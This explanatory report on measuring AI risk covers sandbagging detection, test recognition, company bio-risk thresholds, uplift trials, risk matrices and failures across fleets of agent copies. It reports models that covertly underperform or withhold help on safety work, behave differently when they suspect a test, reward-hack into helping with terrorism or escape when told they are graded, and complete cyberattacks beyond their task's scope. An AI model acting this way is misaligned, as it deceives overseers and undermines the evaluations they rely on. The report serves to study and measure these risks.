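Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the alarm so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only on its weakest kind of harm, and 97% of those in which it was extra cautious only when a trigger phrase appeared. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model's results on a 40-prompt test with its earlier results caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type of run.

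These rates apply to models that were following an instruction. A model trained to evade the checks, or one that chose its answers more carefully, might pass them. Comparing a model with its earlier results also requires results from when it behaved normally, and there would be none if it had recognised every test. Even for models that follow an instruction, most alarms could be false. If one model in 100 underperformed selectively, and the alarm caught 90% of such models but also flagged about 10% of the others, it would flag about 11 of the 100, ten of them wrongly.

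In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI concedes that it would probably miss covert sandbagging.

### More realistic tests

Testers can try to remove the cues that reveal a test. This makes scores more relevant to real use, but the improvement may not last. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may mistake a test environment for a real one and the next may easily recognise it as artificial. Scores on the same test then mean different things for different models.

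A test that isn't fully realistic can still help compare models. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, models that misbehaved less in the tests also tended to misbehave less in real use, although the rates differed. This supports using the scores to rank models roughly, at least similar ones, but not to predict how often any of them will misbehave.

A middle course is to have several models continue the same real conversations or coding jobs while a language model imitates the tools' replies. According to Financial Express, OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models share starting points, the comparison is fairer than one based on whatever tasks each model happened to receive. Inconsistent tool replies can still reveal the simulation, and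 serious failures may be too rare to show up. A failure that occurs in one task out of 100,000 would more likely than not be absent from a sample of 54,000.

AISI's tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra completed an attack on an outside target, beyond the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a smaller set, GPT-5.5 never did. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the difference may come from capability. But Astra's rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Its skill hadn't changed, so the higher rate must have depended partly on how it treated loosely worded limits. Neither test measures Astra's overall propensity to misbehave, so the finding that it had half as many flags as Sol and the finding that it completed attacks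 nearly five times as often can both be correct.

### Records of real use

Data from real use avoid the problem of artificial test settings. In OpenAI employees' daily work, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. This shows that the behaviour occurs outside tests. It is weaker evidence about the effect of describing a request as safety or capabilities work, because the two kinds of request differ in more than their descriptions in daily work.

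The 0.25% figure probably also far underestimates total covert underperformance. In the matched tests, explicit decisions of this kind accounted for only 0.3 of the 5 points that remained after OpenAI excluded refusals, so a monitor that looks for such decisions would have missed most of the lost work.

OpenAI points out that changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models from different periods. Safeguards that block an action also prevent anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour by altering tasks and trying again. These searches can find failures that routine records miss. Like red teaming, they show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

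### Changing what the model believes

None of these methods isolates the effect of recognition. To do that, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. An Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained a version of Claude on faulty exercises that rewarded cheating. It cheated in other graded tasks but, like the ordinary model, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do both.

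Because this model was trained to show the problem, the experiment shows that belief about grading can control serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in released models. Testers could run the same comparison on a released model by adding a cue that suggests a test to half of the runs. A cue that suggests real use is harder to provide, because a prompt insisting that everything is real may itself suggest a test. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could instead weaken the patterns associated with recognising tests. They would also need control runs in which they weaken unrelated patterns by the same amount, because any such interference might change behaviour.

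In the invented example, model B misbehaved in 0.4% of runs and suspected a test in 96%. Suppose that an intervention cut its suspicion to 40% and its measured rate rose to 6%. There would now be two equations for the two unknown rates:

- 0.4% = 0.96 × (rate when suspicious) + 0.04 × (rate when unsuspecting)
- 6% = 0.40 × (rate when suspicious) + 0.60 × (rate when unsuspecting)

The only solution is 0% when suspicious and 10% when unsuspecting, the rates the example began with. The calculation works only if the testers measure suspicion correctly and the intervention changes nothing else. Suppose B still recognised tests in 70% of runs after the intervention, but the testers counted only 40% because B sometimes stopped mentioning its suspicion. Its measured misbehaviour rate would then be 3%, and testers who used the 40% figure would calculate an unsuspecting rate of about 5% instead of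 the true 10%.

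## Risk levels in company safety frameworks

AI companies use test results to decide whether to release a model and with what precautions. They make this decision under safety frameworks, which are published policies that define a few levels of dangerous capability and attach safeguards to each. The levels are ordinal. A model at a higher level can do something more dangerous than a model at a lower one, but the definitions don't quantify the difference.

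Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set risk levels for biological weapons. The table summarises the three frameworks.

| Level | What triggers it | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Not stated | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures |
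| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replacing the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
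| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Not stated | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | A review of the remaining risk before release |
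| Google DeepMind, critical level | Enough help for the same people to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Also a safety case (a documented argument that the release is safe enough) and stronger security |

### Can the levels be matched?

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, and OpenAI's High level are the closest match, since both concern known weapons and people with basic training. But CB-1 requires help with both making and using the weapon, while High requires only help with making it. A model that could help with making a weapon but not with using it might be High at OpenAI and below CB-1 at Anthropic.

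The upper levels match less well. A model that could run the whole production of a known, regulated pathogen would be Critical at OpenAI but might not reach Anthropic's CB-2, because copying a known pathogen doesn't require the rare expertise that CB-2 is about. Google DeepMind has no separate level for new weapons, and its levels also cover nuclear and radiological attacks. It defines its levels by the harm a model would add, which depends on both what the model can do and how many people would attempt an attack.

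The baseline determines what counts as help. If a new model is no better at biology than models that anyone can already download, it adds almost nothing compared with today's internet, but it may add a lot compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents a model from looking harmless merely because other models are equally dangerous.

The meaning of "severe" harm differs between two OpenAI frameworks. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with EU and Californian rules, includes harm from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

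The thresholds also change over time. In March 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its newer threshold for novel weapons. Two Claude models that stayed below "the higher threshold" in different years may therefore have been assessed against different criteria. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

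### Reached, or not ruled out

A risk level can mean either that a model has shown a capability or that the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same model could therefore get a higher level at OpenAI than at a company that waited for positive evidence.

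All three companies leave room for judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, then considers other evidence, such as attempts by experts to elicit dangerous help. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger before it reaches a critical level, and concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

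Models at the same risk level can differ in capability. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. The previous version, Mythos 5.1, already had CB-1 capabilities according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 both fall between the two thresholds. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for the same class of protections for both, though they aren't necessarily equally capable in biology.

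Risk levels of this kind measure a model's capability before safeguards. The risk from a released product also depends on its safeguards and on who has access. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable stronger biology safeguards, so a malicious user would have more trouble reaching its dangerous capabilities.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's first use of its top risk level. The designation called for stronger safeguards. It didn't rank Astra against other companies' models, which OpenAI had not assessed by the same rule.

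### From a score to a level

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

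In the tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below both figures, but Anthropic decided that, on the evidence as a whole, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the lower of the thresholds in its safety framework. It released Opus 4 with the stronger protections as a precaution.

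That caution was sensible, because with so few participants the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. The ratio also depends on the rubric, just as ratios of benchmark scores depend on the mix of questions, so a cut-off of 2.8 is meaningful only for one particular rubric. If a 100-point rubric gained 25 points for steps that everyone got right, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to less than 1.8.

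The evidence on Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold had no such published cut-off. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on research problems, some about viruses that infect bacteria and others about rare earths:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.
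- In the two groups, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report, from this or earlier exercises, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The first two results suggest substantial help, and the last two suggest that the model can't replace a leading specialist. Anthropic had to weigh them against each other, and it kept the level the same even though the estimated time saved rose by almost 80%. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

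In an outside review of the same judgment on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Exercises with human participants are closer to the threat Anthropic worries about, but harder to repeat identically. If two models are tested with different participants or graders, part of the difference in results may come from the people.

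### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps people with little experience do practical laboratory work, which is harder than writing a good plan for it. The study randomly assigned 153 of these novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The five tasks together represented the main stages of a virology procedure. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of a core set of the tasks, before the trial began in June 2025.

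Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the internet group's rate. The difference was not significant, but the results are compatible with both no help from AI and a large relative improvement.

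The separate tasks are more informative because more people finished them. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that they added after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

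*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposes testing whether uplift exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what a company needs to decide. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the interval from Hong and colleagues' trial would include values above and below it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't show whether those models met a definition such as "meaningful assistance", and late-2026 models are far stronger.

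### Whose uplift, and compared with what?

Uplift belongs to a combination of model, people, task and control condition. Here is an invented example with two groups of participants.

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| Trained biologists | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 6 points |

The model helps novices more if uplift is measured as a ratio, and biologists more if it is measured as a difference. Which measure matters depends on the threat. The number of extra successful attacks from each group would be the difference in its success rates multiplied by the number of people in it who try, so novices could still account for most of the extra attacks if many more novices than biologists tried.

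The choice of control group can change measured uplift just as much. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with a search engine, 8% with a chatbot from 2023 and 10% with the new model. Uplift is then 2.0 against the search engine and 1.25 against the older chatbot. The search engine roughly matches the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's lower threshold, and the older chatbot roughly matches the baseline in Anthropic's higher one, so the two companies could run otherwise identical trials and report different uplift. The 2021 baseline is getting harder to recreate because search engines now put AI answers above their results, and testers would have to block those answers.

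### Probability times severity

Risk analysts usually define risk as probability multiplied by severity. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. This calculation needs a real probability and a severity on a ratio scale, such as deaths or dollars.

Many organisations multiply ratings instead. Suppose a committee rates likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5. Risk X gets a 4 for likelihood and a 2 for severity, while risk Y gets a 2 and a 3. X scores 8 and Y scores 6, so X seems worse, but that result depends on what the ratings stand for.

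| What the levels mean | Risk X | Risk Y | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings are real amounts | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 | X |
| Each severity level is ten times the one below | 4 × 10 = 40 | 2 × 100 = 200 | Y |
| Each level of both is ten times the one below | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | X |

All three rows keep the order of the levels, so that order alone is not enough to tell which risk is larger. In the last row, the committee should have added the ratings, because adding exponents is the same as multiplying the amounts. The totals are 6 for X and 5 for Y, so the risk from X is ten times the risk from Y.

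Multiplying probability by severity leaves out some of what matters about a risk, even when the product is correct. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both have an expected harm of 100 deaths, but many people would spend more to prevent the first because a society may not recover from a large enough catastrophe.

### Risk matrices and what they are good for

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, whose cells have colours or labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%, because it puts very different risks in the same cell.

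Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. In one example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each is low below 0.5 and high above it. The matrix rates a risk low if both are low, and medium if only one is high. If worse accidents are rarer, so that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity, every risk rated medium has a smaller product of probability and severity than every risk rated low. For instance, a risk with a severity of 0.375 has a probability of 0.375 and a product of about 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A risk with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65 and a product of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium.

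The assumption is plausible for AI, where minor misuse is common and catastrophic misuse would be rare. A company that used such a matrix to divide its safety budget could spend most of it on the smaller risks.

Risk matrices can be defended as a way to sort cases rather than measure them. In Cox's grid, risks that are high on both axes have a product of at least 0.25, and risks that are low on both have a product of at most 0.25. A matrix can therefore separate these extremes reliably, even though it fails for risks in the middle. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes the matrix as a tool for screening which risks need closer analysis. For that purpose, a committee needs only a rough ranking and an agreement on how to handle the risks in each cell.

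Company capability levels are defensible on the same grounds. Anthropic can decide that CB-2 calls for broader protections than CB-1 without knowing how much more dangerous it is. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy's change log that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It is a mistake, though, to number the levels of several companies and average them, or to treat a move from the first level to the second as equal to a move from the second to the third.

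### Putting AI risk on a probability scale

Engineers of nuclear plants and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) extends this method to AI systems. Assessors work through the aspects of a system that might cause harm, such as its knowledge or its access to tools, and trace pathways from each to effects on society. They assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

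Most of the inputs AI assessors use are expert judgments, because they have few records comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have on how often pumps and valves fail. The framework makes these judgments visible, so a critic can dispute one step in the estimate instead of the final number, but it can't make the judgments accurate.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to connect such estimates to benchmark scores in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and used them to estimate how a given score on a hacking benchmark would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts supplied some of the inputs, and language models imitating experts supplied others. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the range of inputs to produce a distribution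 of harm. The results can be compared as ratios, but they rest on guesses by people and language models about how a benchmark score translates into crime.

Estimates of biological risk have the same weakness. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. It uses them mainly to indicate the size of the harm and decide which scenarios deserve attention. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the probability and severity of biological and chemical risks, but it expresses the resulting tiers in words.

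Multiplying uncertain estimates quickly increases the uncertainty. Suppose expected harm is the product of four estimates, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could typically be off by a factor of about 9. If the same optimistic or pessimistic experts made all four estimates, it could be off by a factor of 81.

Comparisons between two models can be more reliable than either total. If both models would have the same users and the same potential victims, the number of attackers and the damage per attack appear in both products and cancel out of the ratio. What remains is each model's effect on the chance of success. Errors in the shared estimates then don't matter, but the comparison still needs good uplift data for both models under the same conditions. (Whether the risks from several models or copies add up is a separate question.)

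### What regulators require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, for example with labels such as "moderate", a matrix in words, or a matrix with percentages and amounts in euros. Two companies can therefore both comply while using scales that cannot be converted into each other.

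California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. The act defines catastrophic risk for all of them, but each company still chooses its own capability levels. These rules make it easier to see why two companies' levels differ, but they don't standardize the levels.

The EU code is stricter about when a company may do less testing on a new model. The model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been fully assessed. To qualify, it must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in the models or their safeguards that would raise the risk.

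Like a partial order of models, this rule needs no weights but leaves many pairs unranked. Scores alone are not enough to apply it, since a model with weak results on every benchmark could still be riskier if its safeguards were easier to bypass. The company must know enough about the reference model to check this. Under the code, a company is presumed to know enough about its own models, but it usually couldn't examine a rival's unpublished safeguards, so in practice the rule is mostly useful for comparing models from the same developer.

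## From one model to many copies: which quantities add up

Benchmarks and safety frameworks assess a single model, but a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. Only some of the results for one copy scale with the number of copies. Here is an invented example of an agent and a thousand copies of it.

| Quantity | One copy | 1,000 copies | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time per day | 8 hours | 8,000 hours | Add |
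| Energy per day | 5 kWh | 5,000 kWh | Add |
| Cost per day | $20 | $20,000 | Add |
| Expected incidents per day | 0.001 | 1 | Add |
| Failure rate per task | 2% | 2% | Average, weighted by use |
| Arena rating | 1500 | Unknown for a team | Test the team |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | Unknown for a team | Test the team |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | Unknown for a team | Test the team |

When copies do different work, the average failure rate depends on whether each copy or each task counts equally. Suppose 900 copies each do 10 easy tasks a day and fail 1% of them, while 100 copies each do 100 hard tasks a day and fail 5%. The average failure rate across copies is 1.4%, but 590 of the 19,000 daily tasks fail, or 3.1%.

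Ratings, index values and time horizons can't meaningfully be added or averaged. A thousand copies of a model working separately have the same rating as one copy, because each user gets an answer from only one of them. If the copies work together, the team is a new system and needs its own test.

A thousand agents with one-hour horizons don't together have a thousand-hour horizon. If a job has ten one-hour steps that must all succeed, and a different copy does each step with an independent 50% chance of success, the job succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If ten copies try each step independently and a program can check the results, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole job succeeds 99% of the time. The team's horizon therefore depends on the number of copies, whether the work splits into steps, and whether those steps can be checked.

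### What experiments on teams found

Extra copies help most when a program can score every attempt and keep the best. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 such tasks, from writing fast chip code to formal proofs, and let each agent work for 12 hours. Fifty independent copies of a small Qwen model achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100 copies.

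Statistics predicts this slowdown. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + a(N) × σ

where a(N) is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The last 900 copies therefore add less than half as much as the first ten. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten, and the measured value was 69.1.

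Ten agents that shared notes on a forum did better on that task, averaging 79.0. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Across all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents. The average gain falls to about 12% without one mathematics task, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8. These percentages also depend on where zero falls on each task's scoring scale.

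Many jobs have no program that can pick the best attempt. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs without seeing the tests used to score them. On randomly chosen tasks, letting the main agent delegate to parallel copies raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

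The gain from adding copies also depends on which useful steps a single agent skips. On one hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. With a one-sentence instruction to start by examining the original program, the single agent passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 percentage points.

Extra agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures with the same total computing budget. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Teams without a central check amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with one. A statistical model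 that included the type of task and team explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

Copies of one model also tend to give the same answers, which limits what they can add. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

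Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to less than 2. When 30 copies debated questions, their answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. Most of the models were small. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the copies almost always agreed before the debate began, so debate wasn't the only reason their answers were so similar.

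Mixing different models helps more than adding copies of the same one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones.

Even costs can grow faster than the number of copies. If every agent reads one message from every other agent each round, 10 agents read 90 messages and 100 agents read 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of team size, while performance first rose and then fell. The team's cost is still the sum of its agents' costs, but the cost per agent measured on a small team doesn't apply to a larger one.

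### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on a given day, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day. This holds whether or not the failures are linked, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The chance of at least one failure does depend on how the copies' failures are linked. If copies fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If a single cause makes all of them fail together, the chance is 0.1%. The middle column shows a case in which each copy has a 0.05% chance of failing on its own and a shared cause has a 0.05% chance of making all of them fail.

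| | Independent | Partly shared | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures on a day with any | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Which case is worst depends on the harm. If a single failure, such as leaking a dangerous file, is enough for a disaster, independent failures are far worse. If a hospital can handle a few faulty agents but not a thousand at once, linked failures are worse. The expected number of failures is enough to compare the cases only if harm rises in proportion to the number of failures.

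A good safety record can also mislead. If the copies fail independently, the company would see at least one failure on roughly two days out of three and could measure the rate within weeks. If all the copies fail together, there is a 69% chance of no failures in a whole year. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence against a rare shared failure, even though it is strong evidence against frequent independent ones.

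### Shared causes and spread between agents

Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. A faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the mathematics of bank risk to fleets of agents like these. In its basic model, the harm from each agent is the sum of a shared shock and the agent's own independent errors. As the fleet grows, the independent errors average out but the shared shock does not.

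Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring and costs $100 per agent when it does, while each agent's own errors cost $1 on average. The expected cost is $2 per agent. But in a large fleet, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases is $21 per agent, and adding copies doesn't reduce it. If the same $2 came entirely from independent errors, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases would also approach $2 per agent as the fleet grew.

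Failures can also spread from agent to agent, for example when one agent passes on malicious instructions. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the outcome depends on the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses each connection. Large outbreaks become possible when this product exceeds 1. If agents have ten connections and the chance is 8%, the product is 0.8 and an outbreak reaches about five agents on average. If the chance is 15%, the product is 1.5 and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 58% of the fleet. Near the threshold, a small change in the connections can therefore turn a local outbreak into a widespread one. Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can start one in every group.

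Agents may also imitate each other. If each agent adds half of the others' average harm to its own, the fleet's average harm doubles. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents imitate each other more under stress, imitation can create a common risk even among agents that run different models. For example, if each agent's own errors cost $1 and it adds 20% of the others' average cost in calm periods and 80% under stress, the average cost rises from $1.25 to $5.

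This weakens the case for relying on a mix of models, but the agents in that example aren't fully independent, because they all experience the stress at the same time and are all assumed to respond to it. Nagaraj and Lee's claim that monitoring can't reduce irreversible harm also follows from the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption could fail at a company that holds risky actions for approval. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows how linked failures could arise but not how common they are.

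### Are computing operations a unit of intelligence?

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed computing operations as a local unit of intelligence. The unit is local because it applies only to models with the same general architecture and good current training methods. Barak argued that among these models, more training operations generally mean more intelligence. He compared operations to dollars, which measure wealth fairly well within one place and period. He called the measure imperfect and noted that well-tuned small models can compete with much larger ones.

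Training compute is a reasonable basis for ranking similar models, and Ho and colleagues' finding that estimated capability rises with the logarithm of training compute supports this use. But treating compute as a unit of capability also suggests that capability can be added across models, when only the operations can. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points on a capability index, and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 140. Training ten such models separately uses 10²⁶ operations and produces ten models that each score 140. Using the same 10²⁶ operations to train one model produces a score of 150.

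Using more computing operations while a model works doesn't produce proportional gains. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score on the network task from 52.0 to 52.7. A developer can therefore add up computing operations to calculate a project's cost, but not to predict how intelligent the result will be.

### Splitting one risk into shares

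Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among the data, the hardware and the model. Each component gets a risk rating, and one of their theorems states when the total splits exactly into three shares.

The main condition is that multiplying all the ratings by the same number multiplies the total risk by that number (homogeneity of degree one). If the total also changes smoothly with the ratings, each component's contribution is its rating multiplied by the rate at which the total rises with that rating. These contributions sum to the total by Euler's theorem.

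Suppose, for example, that the total risk is √(D × M), where D is the data rating and M is the model rating. If D is 0.4 and M is 0.1, the risk is 0.2. Doubling both ratings doubles the risk, so the theorem applies and assigns 0.1 to each component. But the causes are far from independent, because reducing the data rating almost to zero would remove almost all of the risk, not just the half assigned to the data.

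If the total were D × M instead, doubling both ratings would quadruple the risk. The same calculation would assign the full D × M to each component, so the shares would sum to 200%. A product is plausible if flawed data causes harm only when the model is capable enough to act on it. Multiplying the ratings also requires them to be on a ratio scale.

Banerjee and Raju call the split between components an operational allocation and say it does not show that the components are causally independent. They assign any interaction between components to one component or another. A company can use the shares to help divide a safety budget, but it would need to change one component at a time to learn what each one causes.

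### Rival models that offer the same help

The risk from two companies' models can be smaller than the sum of the risks measured separately. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed without AI, and 30 succeed if the attackers can use model A. Model B, from another company, gives attackers the same help. Compared with no AI, each model alone adds 20 successful attacks. With both available, 30 attacks still succeed, so together they add 20, not 40.

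The added risk of one release, called its marginal risk, therefore depends on what is already available. If either A or B has been released, releasing the other adds nothing. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would prevent no attacks, although withdrawing both would prevent 20. Assigning ten attacks to each company would give shares that sum to the total, but withdrawing one model would still prevent none.

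The combined risk from two models can also be greater than the sum of their separate risks. If model A helps only with planning and model B only with laboratory work, each alone might add no successful attacks, while both together might add many. A model with the same abilities as another can still add risk if it is cheaper, has weaker safeguards or reaches people who couldn't use the other one.

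### Attackers against defenders

The harm from a model that finds software flaws depends on who uses it, because an attacker can break in through a flaw but a software maker can fix it first. Suppose the log-odds of a successful attack equal the attackers' strength minus the defenders', as in the Rasch model. If the two sides start equal and AI adds one unit to the attackers' strength, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%. If AI adds one unit to both, the rate stays at 50%. Since the success rate depends on both sides, no test of the model alone can determine it.

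Records of software flaws for 2026 illustrate this. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 new flaws by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which counted slightly more, attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. It reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

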